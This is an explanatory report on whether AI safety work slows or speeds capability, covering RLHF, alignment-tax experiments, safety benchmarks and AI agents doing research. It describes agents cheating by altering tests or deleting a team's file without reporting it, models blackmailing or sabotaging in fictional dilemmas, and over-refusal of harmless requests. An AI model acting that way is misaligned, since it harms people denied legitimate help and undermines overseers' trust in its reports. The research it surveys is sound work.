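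Both men later revised their estimates but kept their positions. Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50 percent after seeing how fast its audience had grown. Christiano added a note guessing that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, or a few days in total. He still thought the work was worthwhile, and said that people overestimated how much RLHF changed models' behavior compared with the likely alternatives.

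### What alignment research gained

Christiano had never regarded RLHF as a complete solution. It depends on people recognising good answers, which they may fail to do when a system knows much more than they do. He wanted to move on to methods in which AI systems help people judge answers, for example by debating each other or by dividing a hard question into easier ones. These methods also train a model on expensive human judgments, so researchers had to make RLHF, the simpler method, work first. He recalled that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought even RLHF was impractical.

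Some of that plan worked. In 2021 an OpenAI team used RLHF to summarise whole books, which are too long for people to check directly. The model summarised short passages and then summarised the summaries. But Christiano admitted that he had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results with fairly small language models, when the models had to be about 100 times larger. He considered this the best argument against the value of his early work, because researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that worked with smaller models.

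RLHF also gave researchers real failures to study. ChatGPT's answers were often too long, which OpenAI attributed partly to trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more comprehensive. InstructGPT hedged too much, perhaps because OpenAI told its contractors to reward humility. In both cases the model learned what people tended to reward, which wasn't quite what they wanted. A much more capable system might learn to deceive its judges in the same way, and researchers can study the problem now in cases where it is harmless.

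Critics worried that RLHF would make models look safe while leaving deeper problems in place. Christiano replied that researchers could still train models without it, or deliberately use weak judges to see what went wrong. A research team can do this, but a company with a popular product has less reason to keep looking for problems once the visible ones are gone.

Sam Altman thought that the line between the two kinds of work was mostly artificial, though he acknowledged important exceptions. The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* records him saying in March 2023 that "better alignment techniques lead to better capabilities and vice versa", and that RLHF might not be mostly an alignment method. As a chief executive, he had an obvious interest in believing that safety work improves products, but the InstructGPT results largely support him on RLHF.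 They can't show whether the same is true of work that customers never notice, such as research on whether a model is hiding its intentions.

### Human feedback beside checkable tasks

In his 2024 interview, Schulman said that most of GPT-4's improvement since its release had come from the stages of training after pretraining. Pretraining still used far more compute at the time, but he expected the later stages to grow. Since then labs have greatly expanded reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check without human comparisons, such as mathematics problems with known answers and programs that must pass a set of tests. The large reinforcement learning run that OpenAI paused in August 2026 was of this newer kind, which uses far more compute than InstructGPT's 60 petaflop/s-days.

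Human feedback remains useful where there is no reliable automatic check. A test can show that a program runs, but not whether the accompanying explanation is clear or whether the model should have refused the request. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, used both automatic checks and human feedback to train its R1 model, released in January 2025. Fixed rules scored answers to mathematics and programming problems, and reward models based on human preferences scored responses to more general requests. Labs can also have an AI model judge answers against written principles, which reduces the number of human comparisons they need.

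Newer training on automatically checked tasks has probably changed how RLHF relates to capability. In 2022, the same few weeks of training made a model more obedient and more useful, so a lab hardly had to choose between the two. A lab can now make a model much better at programming without asking people which answers they prefer. If the model learns to alter the tests instead of fixing the program, the lab may need human judgment to correct a habit that the automatic reward encouraged. That correction still improves the product, but it uses compute and researchers' time that could have gone into more training on checkable tasks.

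The early RLHF work may also have helped labs learn to run reinforcement learning on large language models. Irving's team had to build much of the software for this in 2018 and 2019. The 2023 estimates largely leave this effect out because they dealt mainly with ChatGPT and the money it attracted. Christiano had argued that RLHF made AI systems more useful without directly adding the kind of capability that makes them dangerous. If experience with RLHF led labs to train today's agents even a few months sooner, that effect would be larger than either man's estimate for ChatGPT. But reinforcement learning was already a large field with its own algorithms and specialists, and training on checkable tasks doesn't require a reward model, so labs might have learned to train agents this way almost as soon without RLHF.

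## Measured effects of safety training and interpretability on capability

Nobody can rerun 2022 without RLHF, but researchers can take one finished model, train it to be safer, and give it the same tests before and after. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as the difference:

alignment tax = test score before safety training − test score after it

A negative result means the model improved. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) counts only losses, so a model that does as well as before has a tax of zero. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause, which assumes what the experiments are meant to test. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues against that assumption because the existing studies measure several different things, and it recommends testing safety and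 usefulness together.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that the effect of RLHF on capability depended on model size. They trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to be more helpful and less harmful. Small models then did worse on many standard tests, perhaps because they have too little room to learn new behaviour without losing something else. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about as well when it contained some. Part of this gain probably came from the helpfulness training, which can bring out abilities a model already has, as it did for InstructGPT.

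The tax reappeared in 2025 in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If it depended only on model size, it should have disappeared as models grew.

### Teaching reasoning models to refuse

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses, going through the set five times. Other researchers had made this 32-billion-parameter model by teaching an ordinary Qwen model to reason. In one version of the data, called DirectRefusal, every response had the same short line of thought and then a refusal. The other version, taken from the SafeChain dataset, had long chains of reasoning.

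They tested the model's reasoning on competition mathematics (AIME24), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500). They also asked it 1,000 new harmful questions and had a separate model judge the answers. All the figures below are percentages.

| Version of the model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
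| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the model's reasoning score by 31 points, to below its level before the model learned to reason. SafeChain removed about half of the harmful answers and lowered the score by 7 points. For each ten-point reduction in harmful answers, the reasoning score fell about five points with DirectRefusal and about two and a half with SafeChain.

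The table also shows that capabilities work made the model less safe. Reasoning training raised the rate of harmful answers from 17 percent to 60 percent, creating much of the problem that the safety training had to fix. The size of the tax therefore depends on which model is the baseline. The SafeChain version is 7 points worse at reasoning than the reasoning model, but almost 16 points better than the original Qwen model, with a rate of harmful answers 14 points higher than the original's.

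Some of these differences are based on very few questions. AIME24 has 30 problems, so SafeChain's ten-point loss there amounts to three problems. Scores fell on all three tests, so the drop is probably not due to chance alone, but the 7-point average loss is only a rough estimate.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model. DirectRefusal lowered each model's GPQA score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek32B's score by only one point, but it reduced the model's harmful answers only from 51 percent to 42 percent. With SafeChain, LIMO32B lost 8 points and gave slightly more harmful answers than before, so there was no trade-off between reasoning and safety in its case.

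The SafeChain paper reported that its dataset improved reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues say their results contradict this. The choice of model might explain part of the disagreement. A DeepSeek model wrote SafeChain's responses, and Huang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek32B lost so little reasoning ability because the examples resembled its own way of reasoning.

A loss of 31 points is probably far more than a careful lab would accept. DirectRefusal taught the model only to stop thinking and refuse, and Huang and colleagues describe their procedure as a simplified version of what companies do. Bai and colleagues, by contrast, had mixed harmlessness training with helpfulness training. Huang's models were larger than the 13-billion-parameter model that had improved in 2022, so the contents of the training data may matter more than the model's size.

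### Making the loss smaller

Several methods are designed to change a model's behaviour while disturbing the rest of the model as little as possible. One averages the model's parameters from before and after safety training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* describes a study of RLHF in which this kind of averaging was the best of several methods for limiting losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering, though a slight loss remained.

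*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* proposes a more selective method, which removes the part of each training step that would harm general ability. Suppose a model had only two parameters, and a safety example called for changing the first by 3 and the second by 4. If the general tests depended only on the first parameter, the method would change only the second. The model would learn less about safety from that step but keep its scores on the general tests. A real model has billions of parameters, so there are often other changes that improve safety without harming general ability. The method preserves general ability only approximately and for small steps, and the lab has to use some extra compute to find which changes to avoid.

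*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists other approaches, including freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning and using safety examples with shorter reasoning. The shorter reasoning is still suited to each question, unlike DirectRefusal's one fixed sentence repeated 1,000 times. *SAVeR$^2$* replaces most of the imitation with reinforcement learning. The model first learns to reason about safety, then practises on examples of moderate difficulty, and a program checks its answers.

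Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) gave the clearest report of safety training with almost no loss of capability. They trained reasoning models on refusals using LoRA, a common technique that confines the changes to a small add-on to the model's weights. They reported that the models became about as safe as with full training and kept their reasoning ability. LoRA also takes less memory than full training.

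Such methods may work because refusal is fairly separate from abilities such as algebra, so a lab can adjust one without damaging the other. *EvalSafetyGap* reviews evidence from selected models that training can change refusals more easily than it changes knowledge and reasoning, and that particular components inside a model are involved in refusing. But a model that has merely learned to refuse may be easy to trick, so a small loss of capability could also be a sign that the safety training was shallow.

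### Safety scores that follow capability

Training experiments measure how safety work affects capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) examined how much safety scores rise simply because models become more capable. The paper calls it "safetywashing" to present such gains as progress on safety.

The capabilities score summarizes how each of 26 chat models did on a dozen capability tests. It is calculated after each test is put on a common scale, using principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. The score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. Mixtral 8x22B, for example, scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

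They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. It is 100 percent for identical rankings, zero for unrelated ones and −100 percent for exact opposites. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 2, 1, 4, 3 on safety, the correlation is 60 percent. Ren and colleagues scored every benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model.

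| What the benchmark measures | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62% |
| Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
| Confidence that matches accuracy | RMS calibration error | 20% |
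| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
| Ethical behaviour in text adventures | MACHIAVELLI | −50% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The other benchmarks often measured what a model tends to do rather than what it knows. More capable models were better at recognising the ethical answer in a quiz but more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

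Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that won't go away as models get larger. If the next model will avoid common misconceptions anyway, a safety team gains little by using its compute on TruthfulQA. It has much more reason to work on sycophancy, which capabilities work seems to make worse. By this argument, safety work needs its own compute only for problems that capabilities work won't solve.

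But a correlation across models doesn't show that capability caused the higher safety score. Companies that spend more on training may also spend more on safety, which would raise both scores even if neither affected the other. A high correlation also doesn't make a safety method useless. A method that raised TruthfulQA by ten points without changing anything else would be real progress, although someone comparing different companies' models couldn't tell it apart from ordinary capability growth. The 2024 models also ranged from tiny to very large, and capability affects the ranking less among models of similar strength.

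### Later comparisons of models

*PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily AI agents turned to harmful tools and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models, was among the least safe, while Claude 4 Sonnet, also a strong model, was much safer. The paper measured capability with ratings from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which Ren and colleagues had treated as an alignment benchmark. The use of the same leaderboard to measure both alignment and capability supports their complaint.

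*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports agent safety tests on up to 22 models. In R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides whether the agent acted unsafely. Models with more general knowledge did better on this test, with a correlation of 0.71. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task a model completes when asked. The correlation between AgentHarm safety and GPQA, calculated from the published scores of 18 models, is only about 0.12. This contrast fits the earlier finding that knowledge about safety follows capability more closely than behaviour does.

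Four of the 18 models scored between 46 and 50 percent on GPQA, but their AgentHarm safety scores, where 1 is safest, were 0.78, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.39. Two versions of Meta's Llama, each with 70 billion parameters, had the highest and lowest of these four safety scores. Low capability can also make a model look safe. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score overall, but it may have failed to finish some of the harmful tasks.

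Wang and colleagues also warn about small samples. Across seven models, AgentHarm and one of the R-Judge scores had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a strong trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Researchers who tested only a few models could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the two kinds of safety conflict.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger sample, with 192 models and eight safety benchmarks. Its method comes from educational testing and estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. A single safety score explained 47 percent of the differences between models. Three separate qualities explained 77 percent: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles requests that are harmful only in context. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated.

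They also found that models that refused more harmful requests refused more harmless ones that merely looked suspicious, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 for the two main refusal tests. Mathematics tests would not detect this. A model can keep all its ability in chemistry and still be less useful to a chemistry teacher whose questions it won't answer. A lab that reports no loss on AIME24 and GPQA may therefore have missed the loss of usefulness that its customers notice most.

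### How often agents cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

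| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

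The small differences may be due to chance, because the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The difference between 4 percent and 51 percent is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although Faisal reports that the company pays for its public evaluations itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

These results show that a company can build a very strong agent that rarely cheats, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much training it took to give GPT-6.2 Astra its low cheating rate, or whether the model would have been more capable without that training. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less often than Claude Opus 5, so a newer model can be safer than its predecessor. Better safety training could explain the change, but so could greater skill, since a more skilful agent has less need to cheat on a task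 it can do properly. The models also rank differently on different dangers. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions planted in the material they read.

Cheating can make an alignment tax look larger than it is. Suppose an agent passes 70 of 100 programming tests, but passes ten of those only by altering the test. After training that stops the cheating, it solves three of the ten properly and fails the other seven. Its score falls from 70 to 63, an apparent tax of seven points, but the number of programs that actually work rises from 60 to 63. A lab that looked only at the score might cut back the safety training even though it had improved the agent's work.

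### What model designers took from interpretability

Interpretability research can affect capability without changing any existing model, because engineers can use its discoveries to design new ones. The best-documented case began with induction heads, which researchers at Anthropic described in 2021 and 2022. These are small mechanisms inside a language model that continue repeated patterns. If "Mrs Dursley" appears in a text and "Mrs" appears again later, an induction head finds the word that followed the earlier "Mrs" and makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" next.

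Most language models use attention, which compares every word with the words before it. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. State-space models avoid this by keeping a running summary, so they need much less computation for long texts. In 2022, however, they were still worse at language than attention-based models.

Late that year, Fu, Dao and colleagues turned the behaviour of induction heads into a simple test to find out why. The model saw a string of random symbols and had to recall which one had followed a special marker. Attention solved the test perfectly, while an existing state-space model was right only about a third of the time. The researchers then designed a layer, H3, that could remember the previous symbol and compare it with later ones, and it solved the test too. A small language model that combined H3 with two attention layers predicted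 text slightly better than an ordinary one, and larger models of this kind could generate text up to 2.4 times as fast as ordinary ones.

Other designers continued in this direction. In 2023, Poli and colleagues reported that their Hyena design matched ordinary models with 20 percent less training compute on passages of about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Gu and Dao used an induction-head test for Mamba, a state-space design that several companies have since combined with attention.

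A 20 percent saving lets a lab do 1.25 times as much training with the same chips. A lab whose compute triples every year, as OpenAI's roughly did, gets the same increase by waiting about ten weeks. The interpretability findings account for only part of the saving, because state-space models already existed and Fu and colleagues also used an older memory test, unrelated to induction heads, that revealed a similar weakness. If the findings account for a tenth of the saving, which is a guess, they saved about a week, and only for labs that adopted such a design. Even the full ten weeks would be a one-time gain.

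The designers' use of the finding took no chips or staff from the interpretability team, because many groups can use a published idea at once. A lab worried about this kind of spillover could publish less, but safety researchers elsewhere would also lose access to its findings.

### Lost points and lost chips

Safety work can lower a model's scores without causing a shortage of chips, or the reverse. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, DirectRefusal training took ten minutes on eight H200 chips, and SafeChain took fifteen. Even at $3 per chip-hour, that is $4 to $6 of compute. DirectRefusal lowered the model's reasoning score by 31 points but took almost nothing from other projects. A safeguard classifier, by contrast, uses chips but doesn't lower the model's own scores.

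The compute that safety training needs can also depend heavily on the quality of the data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing people or sabotaging work in fictional dilemmas. They first trained it on about 30 million tokens of examples in which an AI behaved properly in similar dilemmas, which reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22 percent to 15. Examples that also explained the AI's ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3 percent, and to about 1 percent when the team used 85 million tokens. They then matched the 1 percent rate with just 3 million tokens in which Claude advised users on their own dilemmas. The final training therefore needed little compute, but finding that dataset took a lot of the researchers' time, because they had to write and test many others.

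Losing test points also sets a lab back by a fixed amount, while losing chips sets it back further each year. Suppose a lab's models gain 20 points a year on some test, and safety training takes 2 points off every model before release. Customers then get models about five weeks behind what the lab could have offered, and the gap doesn't grow. Suppose instead that safety research takes a tenth of the chips used for capabilities research. By Gan's square-root rule, progress slows by about 5 percent, which puts the lab almost three weeks behind after one year and about 13 weeks behind after five.

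The points lost to safety training may not slow the lab's research, because its capabilities researchers can keep using a copy of the model from before that training, although that copy may be more likely to misbehave.

Safety and capabilities work begin to compete for chips if the lab decides to recover the lost points. Reasoning training had raised s1.1-32B's average score by about 23 points, and safety training with SafeChain then lowered it by 7, nearly a third of the gain. If each point took as much compute to regain as it did to gain, recovering them would take almost a third as much compute as the original reasoning training. The lab would probably first try a safety training method that lowers scores less.

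## Capable models as tools for safety research

Capabilities work also gives safety researchers models to study and AI agents that can do some of the research. If safety research can make little progress without these, slowing capabilities research slows safety research too, and a lab can defend part of its capabilities spending as a safety expense.

### Anthropic's argument of 2023

The best-known statement of this case is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which says that a major reason the company exists is the need to do safety research on frontier systems.

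Anthropic argued that many of the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability. This is at least partly right. A model that can't follow a long story about a company can't blackmail one of its managers, so nobody could have studied that behaviour in GPT-2.

It also argued that some safety methods work only on large models. Its examples were debate and Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Christiano's experience supports this, because debate and similar methods needed language models about 100 times larger than he had expected.

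Another premise is that researchers need to see how the effects of safety methods change as models grow. In 2022, RLHF lowered the test scores of Anthropic's small models but not its larger ones, which researchers couldn't have learned from the small models alone. But this improvement with size had already appeared at 13 billion parameters, less than a tenth the size of GPT-3, so finding it didn't require the largest model of the day.

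Anthropic's last premise was that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, compelling evidence of the danger is likely to come only from work with large models. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August 2026 fit this premise, since they followed early evidence about that model's own hacking ability. A test on a small model would hardly have persuaded OpenAI to impose them.

These premises are good reasons to give safety researchers access to large models, but the researchers' employer doesn't necessarily have to build them. METR and the UK's AI Security Institute test models that other organisations have built, though their access is limited. METR, for example, had little time with o3. Bowman (2024), however, writes in *The Checklist* that Anthropic's safety work depends largely on its access to frontier technology, which the company could lose by failing to find enough compute or by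 botching a major pretraining run. On this view, Anthropic has to do capabilities work in order to do its safety work.

Anthropic acknowledged a "difficult trade-off" in 2023. It didn't want safety-motivated research to speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but it also didn't want the most safety-conscious researchers to be limited to systems far behind the frontier. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and initially used it for safety research instead of releasing it. So a lab can study a strong model without selling it, at least while it has other funding for chips.

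### What published research needed

*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* tests the argument on 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025. A language model assessed how much each one's main result depended on frontier models, and reached a conclusion for 477 of them.

| What the main result needed | All 477 | 96 most-cited papers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model, or one behind the frontier | 64.4% | 44.8% | A defence against unforeseen failures, tested on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model |
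| Stronger models helped, but weaker ones also showed the result | 32.9% | 47.9% | Agents that blackmail people in fictional companies |
| A frontier model | 2.7% | 7.3% | Teaching OpenAI's o1 to reason about its safety rules |

The need for frontier models varies a lot by field. None of the 43 theoretical papers used one, and 86.5 percent of the 104 interpretability papers needed at most a model behind the frontier. Research on controlling and monitoring AI needed frontier models most often, in 8.9 percent of papers. It is hard to test a method for supervising an untrustworthy model if the model is too weak to evade it.

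Work on open models can also expose faults in methods meant for stronger ones. Activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about what happens inside another model. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which Fornasiere and colleagues built oracles from two versions of the open model OLMo-2, one with a fixation on Italian food and the other with a fixation on military submarines. Each oracle detected the other version's fixation well but often missed its own. The researchers found this problem without a frontier model, and it could also affect a lab that builds an oracle from the model it wants to check.

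The 2.7 percent figure probably understates the need for frontier models. The dataset can't include unpublished work inside the labs, where most such research would be. People outside the labs also tend to choose projects they can do with the models they have. Only 1.1 percent of their papers needed a frontier model, compared with 6.1 percent of papers with an author at a frontier lab. The language model's judgments are rough. The analyst checked ten by hand and agreed exactly with five, though none of the disagreements concerned whether a paper needed a frontier model. Even with instructions that favoured Anthropic's argument, the language model classified only 5 percent of a sample as needing one.

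Which models count as "behind the frontier" also changes over time. In the blackmail study, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 blackmailed someone in 79 percent of trials of the main scenario. R1 was behind the frontier by then, but it would have been among the best models a year and a half earlier. The share of work that needed no model, or only a weaker one, fell from 88 percent before 2023 to 61 percent in 2023, after capable chat models had arrived. So safety research benefits from capabilities progress, but it can usually wait for that progress, which can come from any lab.

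These shares give a rough idea of how much a pause in capabilities progress would reduce safety research. Suppose a one-year pause prevented all the work that needs frontier models and removed a third of the value of the work that stronger models help. The field would still do about 86 percent of a normal year's work, or 77 percent if the most-cited papers are a better guide. This estimate probably overstates the loss, because researchers could still use the frontier models that existed when the pause began.

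### When the argument would tell a lab to stop

Critics reply that the argument can justify any amount of scaling. If researchers solve the problems they find in one model, the lab can say it is safe to build the next. If they don't, the lab can say it needs a stronger model to study the problems or help solve them. After every release, a well-meaning researcher could reason that the current model doubles the speed of alignment research and a slightly larger one would do much more.

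In its 2023 post, Anthropic said that if the evidence suggested that making advanced AI safe was close to impossible, it would sound the alarm and might direct its efforts towards halting AI progress. But it also warned that signs of this could be "sudden and hard to spot", so the lab might not recognise the point at which it should stop. It planned to promise publicly that it would develop models beyond certain thresholds only if it could meet safety standards. That would have answered much of the criticism, but Anthropic later dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop.

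Before training a model, a lab could make the argument easier to test by announcing which safety experiments require that model and what results would stop it from building the next one. If the lab couldn't name any such experiments, safety research would be a poor reason to train the model.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

The 2023 argument was mostly about models as objects of study. Models have since become much more useful as tools for researchers, but most of the evidence for this is too recent to appear in the 477 publications.

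Programmers often look for faults with fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. These tests can't cover every possible input. An input of just 16 bytes has about 3 × 10^38 possible values, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 10^25 years. A formal proof covers every possible input, and a small program can check each step, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof.

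Formally verifying software used to take years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic and its partner Theorem had Claude write proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and it sometimes had to fix a bug before it could prove anything.

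The comparison with seL4 overstates Claude's achievement, because Claude's proofs cover much less. The seL4 team proved that its program did what its specification required. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks at 239 specified entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes and in a simplified model of the computer. A library with such proofs could still give wrong answers. The proofs are still a big advance for security, including the security of the sandboxes that labs use to contain their models.

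The same ability helps capabilities work. A proof checker can score a model's attempted proofs automatically, so a lab that builds tools for verifying software also gets a source of tasks for reinforcement learning.

### Nine copies of Claude on an alignment problem

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents did alignment research themselves. The problem was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise systems that know more than they do. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on it for five days. Each had a sandbox and could store code and share findings on a forum. The agents proposed ideas, designed the experiments and ran them, and Anthropic scored the results like this:

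gap recovered = (strong model's score − weak supervisor's score) ÷ (strong model's best score − weak supervisor's score)

The strong model's best score is what it achieves when trained on correct answers. If the weak supervisor scores 60 and the best score is 80, a method that brings the strong model to 70 has closed half the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap in a week, and the agents recovered 97 percent. In the example, those results correspond to scores of 64.6 and 79.4. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June.

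If the two researchers each worked 40 hours, they recovered about 0.29 percentage points of the gap per hour, compared with about 0.12 for the agents. The last points are probably harder to gain than the first, so this comparison probably understates the agents' productivity. The costs may have been similar, since 80 hours of work costs about $17,000 at the $445,000 salary that OpenAI advertised for a safety researcher. But the lab could start nine more agents the next day if it had the chips, while hiring two more experienced researchers might take months.

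Anthropic reports that the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size it uses in its products. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Agents with a clear score to aim for can try many variations and keep whatever works in the test setting, which may partly explain why the result was weaker elsewhere. Researchers have no such score for whether a model is hiding its intentions.

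Agents are getting better at choosing what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a person was about to take a detour, and asked various models to suggest the next step instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had turned out, preferred the best Anthropic model's suggestion to the person's choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. The comparison favors the models because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the person had chosen badly, so the improvement between the two models is more informative than either figure.

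### From salaries to chips

OpenAI's figures show how quickly this work is starting to take up compute. The August figure comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report, and the latest comes from its sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Tunguz, an investor, read the March figure from OpenAI's chart.

| 2026 | Median researcher's daily use of AI, at list prices | Over 250 working days |
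|---|---|---|
| Late March | $14 | $3,500 |
| Mid-August | More than $600 | More than $150,000 |
| November report | $2,400 | $600,000 |

In March, a typical researcher's AI use cost less than 1 percent of a $445,000 salary. By the November report, it cost more than the salary. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day. List prices overstate what OpenAI spends to run the AI, but they fairly measure the revenue the company gives up if a customer would have bought the same compute.

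Anthropic's finding that Claude led about 26 percent of its AI research and development in August supports the same conclusion. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. One copy of Claude studied how much AI contributed to each kind of work, and another graded the level of automation. 凤凰网 reports that more than 90 percent of the work was at least a collaboration between Claude and people. Because Claude was grading its own contribution, outside checks would be valuable.

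When agents do a larger share of the research, a safety team can grow without taking people from a capabilities team, but it needs more chips. Managers can move chips between projects much faster than they can retrain people. In the week after OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the compute allocated to models of that class for reinforcement learning fell by 59 percent. Work on other models absorbed about 85 percent of what Astra lost, which implies the total fell by only about 2 percent. OpenAI concludes that restricted compute will naturally flow to other uses within its research organisation. Limiting one capabilities project therefore doesn't give safety researchers any chips unless somebody reserves chips for them.

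How much capabilities research loses when a safety team runs AI agents depends on whether labour or compute limits that research more. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as without AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic still didn't think its research as a whole was moving twice as fast. The company has estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress would take about ten times the uplift it saw, or roughly a 40-fold increase in researchers' speed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of five-fold.

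Those two guesses imply that using compute for safety slows progress by different amounts. If progress depends only on labour and compute, as in the Greenblatt formula, a 40-fold requirement means an exponent of about 0.19 for labour and 0.81 for compute. Redwood's guess gives 0.43 and 0.57. Using 6 percent of R&D compute for safety, as Anthropic did in July, would then slow progress by about 5 percent in the first case and 3.5 percent in the second. This calculation treats making researchers faster as equivalent to hiring more of them, which is only roughly true. If Anthropic is right that faster researchers add so little, each chip it uses for safety research slows its progress more than the earlier estimates suggested.

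Safety researchers outside the labs usually have to pay list prices for AI. A $10 million gift could pay 50 researchers $200,000 each for a year, but only 12 if it also had to cover each researcher's AI use at OpenAI's median rate. Each of the 12 might get much more done, but a non-profit that can't afford the agents will fall behind the labs' own safety teams.

### Whether capabilities research gains more

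OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher", but adds that it can't assume safety progress will keep pace. Safety may lag partly because capabilities results are often easier to check. For example, Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model, and an agent can measure its progress on this task by timing the code. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about three times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach four times.

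Suppose agents do easily checked work ten times as fast as people but can't help with the rest, and that such work takes up 80 percent of the time spent on capabilities research but only half of the time spent on safety research. Capabilities research would then go about 3.6 times as fast as it does now, and safety research about 1.8 times as fast.

| Agents' speed on easily checked work | Capabilities research speeds up by | Safety research speeds up by |
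|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.6 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 4.8 times | 2.0 times |

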